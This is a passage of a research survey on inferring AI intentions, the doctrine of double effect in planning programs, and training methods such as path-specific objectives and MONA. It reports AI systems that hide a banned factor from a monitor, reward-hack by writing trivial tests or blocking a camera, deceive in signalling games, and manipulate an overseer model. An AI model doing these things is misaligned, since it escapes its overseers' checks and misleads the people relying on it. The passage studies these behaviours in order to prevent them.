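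Trained habits also make it hard to infer intentions from behaviour. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have chosen its words to mislead the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. A test based on the behavioural definition would be to switch the monitor off, tell the model so and see whether it starts to mention nationality. If it did, this would be some evidence that it had been hiding something. A negative result would be less informative, because the model might ignore the news out of habit or disbelief.

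Learning to infer beliefs and desires from large amounts of behaviour might avoid these problems. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some of the places are closed. A neural network learned to infer both the preferences and the beliefs from the pedestrians' routes. It infers beliefs from differences between a pedestrian's long-term and recent habits. For example, a pedestrian who has stopped visiting their usual café probably thinks it has closed.

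The pedestrians might instead have stopped liking coffee. The inference works because the simulation never changes anyone's preferences, and the network could learn it because the simulator supplied the true beliefs and preferences as training examples. Doering and colleagues note that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states, and that outside a simulation there are no correct answers to learn from. They don't claim that behaviour alone would be enough to identify those states. A language model's preferences may shift with every prompt, so we can't simply assume the stability that the inference about the pedestrians depends on.

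### What an agent says it is doing

Many recent language models write out a chain of thought before they act, which can give evidence of intent that their behaviour doesn't. In the "monkey" conversation, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first. This is evidence that it intended the user's saying "monkey" as a means, which would be hard to establish from its messages alone. But Ward and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to output its reasoning, so it might have written a plausible plan because they asked for one.

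Smith and colleagues think that when a model clearly states an intention to deceive, it is generally safe to label the behaviour deceptive. They trust such statements in current models because the most sophisticated deception they know of in language models still relied on written reasoning, and models are much less capable without it. If an agent can't carry out a complicated plan without writing it down, the text probably helps produce the action.

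The same argument doesn't let us conclude that an agent has no harmful intention just because it hasn't written one down. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect the agent's actual reasoning, and a simple intention may not need writing down. Smith and colleagues also expect the evidence to weaken, because future models may do more thinking without text, reason in a form that people can't read, or learn to disguise what they write. An auditor who relied only on stated intentions would then clear agents that had learned to leave harmful ones out.

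Stated reasoning is therefore better used as a source of hypotheses for behavioural tests. If a model writes that it needs the user to say "monkey", we can have the user say it in his opening message and see whether the model skips that step. Agreement between the reasoning and the response to the intervention is stronger evidence than either alone, because a reason to doubt one often doesn't apply to the other. Smith and colleagues add that agents which use tools may be easier to interpret than chatbots. A chatbot only produces text, so when it contradicts itself it is hard to tell which statement reflects its belief. With an agent, we can also check whether its actions contradict what it says.

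### Telling two motives apart

Stated reasoning and behavioural tests might work together. For example, suppose several agents taking a cybersecurity test break into a computer that holds both the answer keys and the scoring program. They may have wanted to steal the answers or to find out how the scorer works.

Suppose also that the agents write at length about the scorer in their reasoning and hardly mention the answers. An investigator could reasonably judge that they were mainly interested in the scorer, but should be cautious, since several motives could have contributed to the break-in and different agents may have had different motives.

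The behavioural definition suggests a further test of the judgement. A researcher could give similar agents a full description of the scorer, leave the answer keys where they were, and see whether the agents still try to break in. If they stop, that supports the investigator's reading. Giving them the answer keys instead would be less informative, because agents that wanted to understand the scorer only to get a high score would then have no reason to attack, even if they had never been after the answers. The experiment would have to use a simulated target, and the agents might recognise it as one, as Gemini seems to have recognised the MASK prompts. They might then hold back for a reason unrelated to the scorer.

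## Double effect as a rule that a planning program can check

A planning program is easier to check than a trained network because its programmers can write down its causal model and goals. A few groups have used such programs to automate the doctrine of double effect. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and lists three applied frameworks for double effect and seven for utilitarianism.

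### Five clauses and a theorem prover

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, permit an action if

1. it is not forbidden,
2. its net benefit is greater than some positive threshold γ,
3. the agent intends good effects and no bad ones,
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones, and
5. if there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way.

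One approach represents the situation as a list of axioms in a logic that can express what is true at each moment and what an agent believes, intends and ought to do. An automatic theorem prover then checks whether the clauses of double effect hold.

An action passes clause 1 if the prover can't derive that it is forbidden. For clause 2, the program adds up the utility of everything the action makes true, subtracts the utility of everything it makes false, and sums the result over every moment up to a chosen time horizon. An action passes clause 3 if the prover can derive that the agent intends at least one good effect and can't derive that the agent intends a bad one. The program therefore misses any harmful intention that doesn't follow from the axioms.

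Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think clause 5 captures an important part of how people use the doctrine, but they left it out of the formal version. The clause requires the program to reason about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is computationally hard.

### Deleting whatever the harm involves

To check clause 4, the program deletes every axiom that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the good effect then no longer occurs, the harm was a means to it.

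Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two trolley problems in which a trolley is about to kill two people. The agent can save them by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill a third person in one problem, and by pushing the third person in front of it in the other. Each death has a utility of −1, and γ is 0.5. If the third person is deleted, switching the trolley still saves the two, but pushing doesn't because there is nobody to push.

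| | Switching the trolley | Pushing the person |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Clause 4 | Passes, in 0.49 s | Fails, in 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |

Checking clauses 1 and 3 took another 0.57 seconds for both problems together. Clause 3 made no difference to the verdicts because the axioms included an obligation to save the two people, from which the prover derived an intention to save them, and nothing in the axioms implied an intention to kill anyone. The time horizon could have made a difference, because the trolley reaches the pushed person before it would have reached the other two. A very short horizon would therefore count that death but not the deaths it prevents.

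Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their test for means is far from perfect. In their example, a bat hits a window and breaks it. The test correctly implies that the blow was a means of breaking the window, but partly because the test also deletes the window.

The classification also depends on how the axioms are written. Suppose one axiom states that Bob's fire destroys both his garage and Alice's car. Deleting everything that mentions the car then also deletes the destruction of the garage, so the insurer doesn't pay, and the loss of the car counts as a means. If the garage and the car have separate axioms, the loss of the car counts as a side effect.

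A more serious problem arises when the person harmed is also the obstacle. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes using the same clauses in a program that controls guns. In one simulation, the prover took less than a second to derive that the program must lock a would-be mass shooter's gun. In another, it took three seconds to derive that the program must not stop the police from killing a shooter to save four officers.

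Under the deletion test, the shooter's death doesn't count as a means of saving the officers, because without him they would be in no danger. Defenders of killing in self-defence may welcome this. But the test also implies that when a criminal murders a witness so that she can't testify against him, her death is a side effect, because without her there would be no testimony and he would go free.

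### What the checker has to know about the agent

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that nobody can verify that an agent complies with the doctrine without access to the agent's intentions. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and does so when it can. The doctrine forbids that car's action but permits the other's.

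They also argue that one can't always derive intentions from utilities. Most people would be delighted to win a million dollars, but they don't intend to, because they know they almost certainly won't. This is a good argument against inferring intentions from a utility function alone. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intending to affect a variable (Definition 4.4) also uses the causal model and the alternatives, and it can distinguish the two cars.

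Suppose a person's death is worth −100 to both cars. A dog's death is worth −1 to the ordinary car and 1 to the car that likes killing dogs. We compare hitting the dog with hitting the person:

| Guaranteed | Ordinary car: value of steering at the person | Dog-killing car: value of steering at the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 | −100 |
| The person survives | 0 | 0 |
| The dog dies | −101 | −99 |
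| Both | −1 | 1 |

Hitting the dog is worth −1 to the ordinary car, so the car would have no reason to hit it if the person's survival were guaranteed. Hitting the dog is worth 1 to the dog-killing car, which would still have a reason to do so unless the dog's death were guaranteed too, so only the dog-killing car intends the dog's death.

This calculation uses each car's own preferences. The utility function in clause 2 measures how good the effects are, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord can say that the two cars have the same utility function. A checker that calculates intentions needs both a function for the agent's preferences and one for how good the effects are.

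In some planning programs the intentions are explicit. A STRIPS-style planner has a stated goal and a set of actions, each with preconditions and results. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest counting a harm as a means if it is a precondition of some action that comes before the action that produces the good effect. Their wording misses the case of a robber who kills a bank guard with gas to reach the safe. The guard's death is a precondition of opening the safe, but opening the safe is also the action that gets the robber the money. The definition would count the death as a means if getting the money took a separate, later action.

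### Harm as a but-for cause

Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, took a different approach, combining a logic of agency with causal graphs. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned this into software. A HERA model has true-or-false variables for actions and their consequences, an equation for each consequence, and utilities. The modeller also lists what the agent intends by each action. An action is permissible if

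- it is not bad in itself,
- the agent intends no bad consequence and at least one good one,
- no bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one, and
- the total utility of its consequences is positive.

In one example, a care robot has the goal of getting an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. It falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it can't motivate him. His false belief has a utility of −1, but it leads him to exercise and become healthy, which has a utility of 5. HERA forbids the lie because he would not have exercised without the false belief. It permits diverting the trolley in the standard trolley problem.

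It also permits the crew of a sinking boat to throw the heaviest person overboard to save the other three. He would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. The but-for test showed the same weakness when Carol was waiting to burn down Bob's garage.

Pereira and Saptawijaya used logic programs to apply double effect. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, these programs use counterfactual reasoning to check whether a harm is a means, but they work with whole propositions and can't represent general statements about people or quantities.

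The murdered witness shows how a counterfactual test differs from the deletion test. HERA would set her death to false and leave everything else in place. She would then testify and the criminal would go to prison, so her death was a means to his freedom. Pereira and Saptawijaya's approach should give the same answer if it considers what would have happened had she not died. The deletion test considers what would have happened if she had never existed, which is the wrong comparison when someone kills her to stop her from doing something.

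HERA's test also has a loophole. In the loop version of the trolley problem, if a single variable represents both hitting the man and killing him, his death is a but-for cause of the rescue, so HERA forbids pulling the lever. If a second man stands beside him and either man's body would stop the trolley, neither death is a but-for cause, because the other would have been enough. HERA therefore permits killing two men where it forbids killing one. Definition 4.4 avoids this by counting each death as intended, since pulling the lever is worth −2 but doing nothing would be worth −1 if one of the deaths were guaranteed.

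### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe using a re-implementation of HERA to control a simulated smart home. The house was on fire at night. The program could turn on the lights and tell people to leave, but people could leave only if they could see. Getting everyone to safety had a utility of 10, and having the lights on had a utility of −1 because it used electricity.

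They expected the program to turn on the lights and evacuate the house, but it ruled out this plan because a bad consequence (the lights being on) was a means to a good one. In their model, the plan also breaks the rule against intending anything bad, because they listed the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on.

Dennis and Fisher at first disagreed with their co-authors about how to fix the model. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. This makes the lights neutral and the electricity use a side effect, so the program can evacuate the house. They take this as evidence that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a system's values in advance, because many people would have approved this model without noticing the problem. They recommend also checking formally that the program makes the right choice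 in specific scenarios, such as evacuating whenever there is a fire.

### How people weigh intentions against lives

These programs either permit an action or forbid it. In their 2015 study of moral dilemmas, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead predict the probability that a person will judge an action permissible:

P = w · P(intention) + (1 − w) · P(lives)

P(intention) = 1 / (1 + exp(−7(0.3 − q)))

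P(lives) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 · Δ))

Here q is the probability that the agent intended harm, Δ is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, and w is the weight on intention, set at 0.8. To find q, the model starts with agents that have a range of desires, including a few that want people dead, and keeps those that would have acted as this agent did.

Suppose someone saves five people and kills one, so that Δ is 4 and P(lives) is 0.77. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they intended harm, P(intention) is 0.80 and the overall prediction is 0.80. If the chance is 60 per cent, P(intention) falls to 0.11 and the prediction to 0.24. If they certainly intended harm, the prediction can't rise above about 0.21 however many lives they save, so this weight makes intended harm nearly an absolute bar.

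To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed 11 versions of the trolley problem to 100 people recruited online. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, and the agent always threw the switch. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible and whether the agent did it in order to kill the people on the side track.

Participants found the action more permissible the more lives it saved, and less permissible if it killed the brother. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95. The paper also plots the predictions of models that use only intention or only lives, but gives no correlations for them, so it is hard to say how much better the combined model is.

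All 11 versions used the ordinary side track, on which nobody's death is a means of saving anyone. The versions differed in how likely it seemed that the agent wanted somebody dead. For example, participants found it highly impermissible to kill two strangers to save one, but permissible if the one was the agent's brother. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people care about malice, but it doesn't test whether they object to harm as a means, which clause 4 and HERA's but-for condition forbid. To show that people do object to it, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier findings that people disapprove more of pulling the lever in the loop case than in the ordinary one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that the group later tested a successor to this model on many more dilemmas.

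An example in the 2015 paper shows why a program should check whole plans rather than individual steps. One person is on the main track, five are on a side track, and a second switch leads from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch looks terrible on its own because it sends the trolley towards five people, but if the agent also plans to throw the second, the plan spares everyone.

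### A procedure that calculates the intentions

HERA's modeller lists the agent's intentions, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive theirs from obligations that they wrote into the axioms. Definition 4.4 lets a program calculate them instead. The program needs a causal model with probabilities, its own utility function, a set of possible plans and a default plan, such as doing nothing. It also needs a list of forbidden actions, a list of benefits and harms with a number for each, and an exchange rate k, which is the amount of benefit needed to justify one unit of harm. It accepts the default, and checks every other plan as follows:

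1. Reject the plan if it includes a forbidden action.
2. List the harms that the plan makes more likely than the default does.
3. Use Definition 4.4, with the default as the only alternative, to find what the program would intend by the plan. Reject the plan if this includes a harm from step 2.
4. Reject the plan if a harm from step 2 is a but-for cause of anything the program would intend.
5. Reject the plan if its expected benefit is less than k times its expected harm.

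The program then follows the accepted plan with the highest utility.

Step 4 covers some means that Definition 4.4 misses. One is the burning of Alice's car when the fire spreads to it from the garage and Bob's insurer pays only if both burn. Bob wouldn't be paid if the car didn't burn, so step 4 rejects his plan. In the loop with two men, the but-for test fails and step 3 rejects the plan.

Now take the original garage story, in which lighting the fire is worth 79 to Bob and he intends the payout and the destruction of his garage. Let the forbidden list be empty, let k be 1, and count his gain of 79 as the benefit. Alice's loss is 10. The verdict depends on what else we list as a harm:

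| Harms listed | Steps 3 and 4 | Step 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's car | Pass | 79 against 10 | Accepted |
| Alice's car and Bob's garage | Fail, because he needs the garage to burn | Not reached | Rejected |
| Alice's car and the payout, as a loss to the insurer | Fail, because the payout is his aim | Not reached | Rejected |
| Alice's car and, as a separate variable, the insurer's loss of 100 | Pass | 79 against 110 | Rejected |

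With only the car on the list, the program accepts arson for insurance money. Adding arson to the forbidden list would prevent this, and so would setting k at 8 or more. But the procedure can't account for fraud's harm to insurers unless someone has specified that harm.

The last two rows describe the same harm to the same company. If we list the payout itself as a harm, the plan fails no matter how much the money is worth to Bob. If we treat the insurer's loss as a further consequence of the payout, it becomes a side effect that a large enough benefit can outweigh. If the money were worth 200 to him instead of 100, his gain would be 179 and the program would accept the plan. Dennis and Fisher reclassified harm in the same way to get people out of the burning house, which corrected an absurd verdict. In Bob's case, the change permits fraud if the benefit is large enough. The procedure cannot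 distinguish good uses of this change from bad ones, so someone has to decide which effects are harms in themselves and which merely lead to harm.

The choice of default also matters. Because the program always accepts the default, it always has a permissible plan, whereas it could have none if it had to avoid every harm that it obliquely intended. But in the smart home, the default is to leave people in a burning building. A designer could make evacuation the default in a fire, but would again have to anticipate the situation.

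A program can apply double effect without being certain how good or bad each outcome is. Lindner and colleagues let a robot assign probabilities to several HERA models with different utilities and update them when it sees people praise or punish actions or outcomes. In their example, the robot doesn't know whether baking a cake is good or whether killing three people is good. It initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to double effect permitting the killing. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone punish a death, that probability falls only to 0.2. A designer who lets a program learn what counts as harm must therefore also decide how sure it has to be before it acts.

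## Whether training can produce agents that do not intend harm

A double-effect checker needs written goals, which a trained network doesn't have, so developers can influence what the network intends only through training. They could test the network for harmful intentions and penalise it whenever they find one, or they could design the training objective so that the network gains nothing by causing the harm. The second approach is simpler to start with because it doesn't require a test for intention.

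### Cutting a variable out of the training signal

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply the second approach to parts of the world that they call *delicate*. It is hard to write a good reward for these, and an agent could easily damage them by trying to influence them. A user's political opinions are an example. A company can't easily say which opinions its recommender should encourage, but if it leaves opinions out of the reward, the recommender may still change them to get more clicks.

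Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the delicate variable, Z.
2. Choose a default action and estimate z̄, the value Z would have had under it.
3. Score each possible action a by the utility it would bring if Z took the value z̄ and everything else responded normally: score(a) = E[U(A = a, Z = z̄)].
4. Train the agent to maximise this score instead of its actual utility.

The estimate z̄ must not depend on the agent's action. The score then contains no path from the action through Z to utility, so it creates no instrumental control incentive on Z. By the graphical criterion of Ward and colleagues, an agent that maximises this score can't intend to affect Z.

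A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Gorman, gives a numerical example of the effect. A recommender queues five posts for a user, who leaves as soon as he doesn't click on one. He clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5. He clicks on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes him like pandas enough to click on every later panda post.

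| Posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if his opinion of pandas never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises clicks shows a user pandas. If we treat the user's opinion of pandas as the delicate variable and hold it at its original value, the recommender shows the user cats instead and gets about one click fewer.

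Holding a variable at its original value makes sense if it would hardly have changed anyway. Otherwise, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a rule for how the variable usually changes or, better, simulating how it would have changed under a policy the designers trust.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three versions on a simulated recommender from earlier research, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked became more active, and users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Training regularly replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best. This favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that it was calculated with users' preferences held at their default values.

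Over 100 runs, each version slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Users' activity, which the researchers had not treated as delicate, changed about as much as before.

Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster, because showing people what they like makes them like it more. The same can happen in the panda example. If the user clicked on a first panda post with probability 0.55, five panda posts would score 1.16 with his opinion held fixed, compared with 0.97 for cats. The recommender would then show him pandas and make him obsessed with them, even though it had no incentive to make him obsessed.

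Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only for *stable* variables, which an agent is unlikely to damage unless it tries to. They note that an example can show that a variable is unstable, but that stability seems hard to prove.

Armstrong and Gorman describe a less obvious way the influence can continue. A mobile game matches a newcomer with a skilled opponent who carries an expensive sword. The newcomer loses, credits the sword for the opponent's win and buys one. To prevent this, the designers could reward the matching program for the purchases that would be expected if the newcomer's opinion of the sword had not changed. But the match also teaches the newcomer about the game, which affects purchases too. If what newcomers learn is correlated with what they come to think of the sword, the program may choose the same opponents as before.

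Everitt and his co-authors, who had defined control incentives, agreed that an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still influence it as a side effect. They had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because the program could learn to act just as it would if it were manipulating the newcomer on purpose.

The default value is also difficult to estimate outside a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify these effects when they extend over more than one time step. Designers need a causal graph and some way to measure the delicate variable, which is hard if that variable is a person's beliefs.

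### No reason to cause the harm and no reason to prevent it

A path-specific objective gives an agent no reason to use a harm as a means, which is part of what the doctrine of double effect requires. The doctrine also requires a proportionate reason for the harm and, in some versions, an effort to avoid it, but the objective may not penalize the agent for causing the harm.

Bob's example illustrates both effects. Suppose again that his fire has a 0.9 probability of spreading to Alice's car, that he would regret its loss, and that he can push the car closer to the garage or move it to safety. We now train him with the car as the delicate variable and staying indoors as the default, so we calculate his score as if the car always survived.

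| Bob's action | Harm to Alice | Utility if the insurer pays for the garage alone | Score | Utility if the insurer pays only when the car burns too | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lights the fire | 9 | 74.5 | 79 | 64.5 | −21 |
| Pushes the car closer first | 10 | 73 | 78 | 73 | −22 |
| Moves the car to safety first | 0 | 78 | 78 | −22 | −22 |

When the payout depends on the car, the training works well. Bob would have pushed the car closer to the fire without it, but now he stays indoors. When the insurer pays for the garage alone, the training raises the expected harm to Alice from 0 to 9. Bob would have moved the car to safety without the training, but now the car's survival doesn't affect his score and moving it takes effort, so he leaves it where it is.

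Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues has a similar result. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 10 by a short path and 1 by a long one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because it is scored as if the person will stay put.

The researchers then gave this agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, and it often would be. But the agent goes off to get its ice cream while someone it has just pushed is in the river, and its objective gives it no reason to help. (The simulation had no rescue action.)

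One remedy is to combine the two approaches by subtracting a penalty of λ times the harm, as in the harm-averse objective of Richens and colleagues. The penalty must depend on what actually happens to the car. When the insurer pays for the garage alone, Bob's score for lighting the fire becomes 79 − 9λ, so he moves the car first if λ is above 1/9. If he could not move it, he would light the fire only if λ were below about 8.8, which is a rough test of whether the harm is proportionate. When the payout depends on the car, he still stays indoors. Under this combined objective, harm can count against a plan but never in its favour, which is close to what double effect requires.

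This works for a car because we can put a number on its loss. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for variables where we can't put a number on the loss, such as a user's opinions. We can't calculate the penalty if we don't know which changes in those opinions are harmful.

The *UAI 2023 tutorial* on causal incentives presents an alternative called an impact measure, which penalises any difference between a user's actual preferences and those he would have had after seeing safe content. This gives the recommender a reason to be careful without requiring the designers to say which opinions are good. However, it also gives the recommender a reason to control opinions. If the user changed his mind after reading something good, the recommender would benefit from changing it back.

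### Deception in two small games

Both approaches appear in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), by Sahbane, Ward and Åslund. They use a definition of deception that Ward, Everitt and two colleagues based on intention. One agent deceives another about a statement if

- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision,
- the other agent believes the statement, which is false, and
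- it does not believe the statement itself.

An agent counts as believing a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false.

In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat. A second agent, the target, sees the signaller's action but not its strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target's best policy is to attack only if the signaller retreats.

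| Signaller's policy | If strong | If weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Without any safeguard, the signaller learns always to defend. It does so to prevent an attack, because the honest policy would be better if the target were certain not to attack. When the signaller is weak, the target wrongly believes that it is strong, so the signaller deceives the target.

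Sahbane and colleagues first tried a path-specific objective that removes the signaller's influence on the target from its training signal. The signaller then gains only by doing what suits its strength, so it learns the honest policy. They also tried *shielding*, which starts from a policy known to be safe and searches for better ones. A program checks each candidate in every setting and rejects any that deceive. Shielding also produced the honest policy.

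The methods gave different results in the second game. The target bets on a number that only the signaller can see, and the signaller sends a report. The signaller usually gains if the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. With a path-specific objective, which removes the signaller's influence on the target from the training signal, the signaller had nothing to gain from any report and learned nothing. With shielding, it learned the best honest policy. A path-specific objective treats all influence on the target alike, so it prevents teaching and honest persuasion as well as deception.

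Shielding can distinguish these because it tests for deception directly. But the test was unusually easy here because each agent made one decision, the target's policy was fixed, and the program had an exact model of the game in which it could check every setting. Sahbane and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and note that checking every setting might be impossible in larger problems.

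### Rewarding one step at a time

On a long task, designers may not know in advance which variable an agent could misuse. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid having to choose one by removing all later events from the training signal for each action. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its current reward plus all its future rewards. MONA trains it to maximise

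current reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* proves that an agent trained with MONA has an instrumental control incentive on its current state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has this incentive on all of them. MONA should therefore prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want.

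In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model since replaced by newer ones, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The second depended mainly on how many of the tests the program passed.

Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both earn a reward of 1, and that the program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total reward is 2, compared with 1.6 for the thorough ones. MONA counts only the reward for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so it gives the model no incentive to make its tests trivial.

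The results fit this pattern. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better, held-out tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. But when two kinds of test earn equal rewards, the model's existing habits determine which it writes, so MONA presumably did well here partly because those habits were good enough.

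In a second experiment, an agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, which earned twice the reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the designers wanted.

MONA fits the doctrine of double effect better than a path-specific objective alone, because the overseer can supply the concern for side effects that the objective lacks. An overseer who foresees a harm can withhold approval or decide that the benefit justifies the harm. But if the overseer fails to foresee a harm, the agent has no more reason to avoid it than the trained Bob had to move the car.

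The approval has to be a real prediction. In a third experiment, on loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues instead calculated the approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The agent learned to manipulate the copy, and the reward hacking returned.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could write a program that stores the expected answer to each test. An agent may also try to make the overseer think well of a bad action. And MONA rules out some good strategies that no overseer would understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA could have found Move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that initially baffled expert players.

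All these methods control the training objective, but an agent can learn a different goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the right although its designers had rewarded it for getting the coin. An agent could likewise learn a goal that causing harm helps it achieve, even if causing harm never raised its score in training. Farquhar and colleagues similarly note that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that a model has no other reason to do it.

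### Evading a penalty on intention

A well-designed objective doesn't guarantee good intentions, so developers might also want to test for bad ones and penalise them. Training against such a test could still go wrong, even if the test applied Ward and colleagues' definition without error and used the agent's true utilities.

The factory's night shift brings a profit worth 10 and keeps a rival awake. Suppose a program runs the factory and has learned to value the rival's lost sleep at 1. If the shift costs 0.5, the program intends to keep him awake, because it would still have a reason to run the shift if the profit were guaranteed either way. If the shift costs 1, it would have no such reason, so it doesn't intend the harm. Suppose also that the program loses 2 whenever it intends the harm, and that this penalty is left out when calculating what it intends.

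| Cost of the shift | Value before the penalty | Does the program intend the harm? | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | Yes | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | No | 10 |

If the program can waste electricity, training with any penalty above 0.5 will teach it to waste 0.5 of it, and the rival will still lie awake. The program doesn't have to deceive anyone or know how the test works, because training reinforces whatever avoids the penalty.

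The developers could prevent this by including a quiet machine in the reference set, which would reveal the intention no matter how much electricity the program wasted. But they would have to think of the right alternative for every harm the program might value.

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent can avoid a penalty on intent while losing even less utility, because an agent that does slightly worse than some policy in the reference set intends nothing. Suppose we penalise Bob for intending to destroy his garage, and the reference set includes waiting for dry weather. He can escape the penalty by lighting the fire without checking the weather, which lowers his utility by only 0.1, so the penalty gives him a reason not to check.

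A penalty on harm doesn't have this weakness, because wasting electricity doesn't improve the rival's sleep. An agent can still exploit mistakes in how we measure harm, but it can't escape the penalty just by changing its reasons for causing it.

Real tests for intention would make further mistakes. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that whether a record of behaviour is intentionally misaligned depends on its relationship to an agent. Two agents may give the same wrong answers on a test of dangerous capabilities, one by mistake and the other on purpose. A classifier that sees only the answers has to guess which agent gave them. If we train agents against it, we reward them for making deliberate failures look like mistakes.

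### What models have learned under a monitor

Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment provides some evidence about what happens in practice. Its main result, which Smith and colleagues discussed, was that a model described applicants of some nationalities more critically without mentioning their nationality. The experiment used made-up data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor almost never penalised it.

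To check the cause, the researchers changed the applicants' nationalities and left everything else the same. The model's performance fell sharply. In one example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher had identical finances, but the model praised the Welsh teacher's low debt-to-income ratio and warned that the English teacher had very little disposable income. A model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationalities made no difference to it.

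The experiment shows that a monitor can report almost no violations while the model goes on using the factor that the monitor is supposed to prevent it from using. It doesn't show that the penalty taught the model to hide its reasons. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used nationality without mentioning it. Their follow-up, *MONA three month later*, reports that this happens even without pressure from a monitor. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality.

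Other recent evidence is mixed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect signs of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour, and gives current language models as a partial success. It also lists a study by the research organisation FAR, which found that training a model against a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at evading the detector. A penalty therefore doesn't always teach evasion, but developers can't tell from a clean result on the test used in training whether the model has improved or learned to evade the test.

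### Keeping a test in reserve

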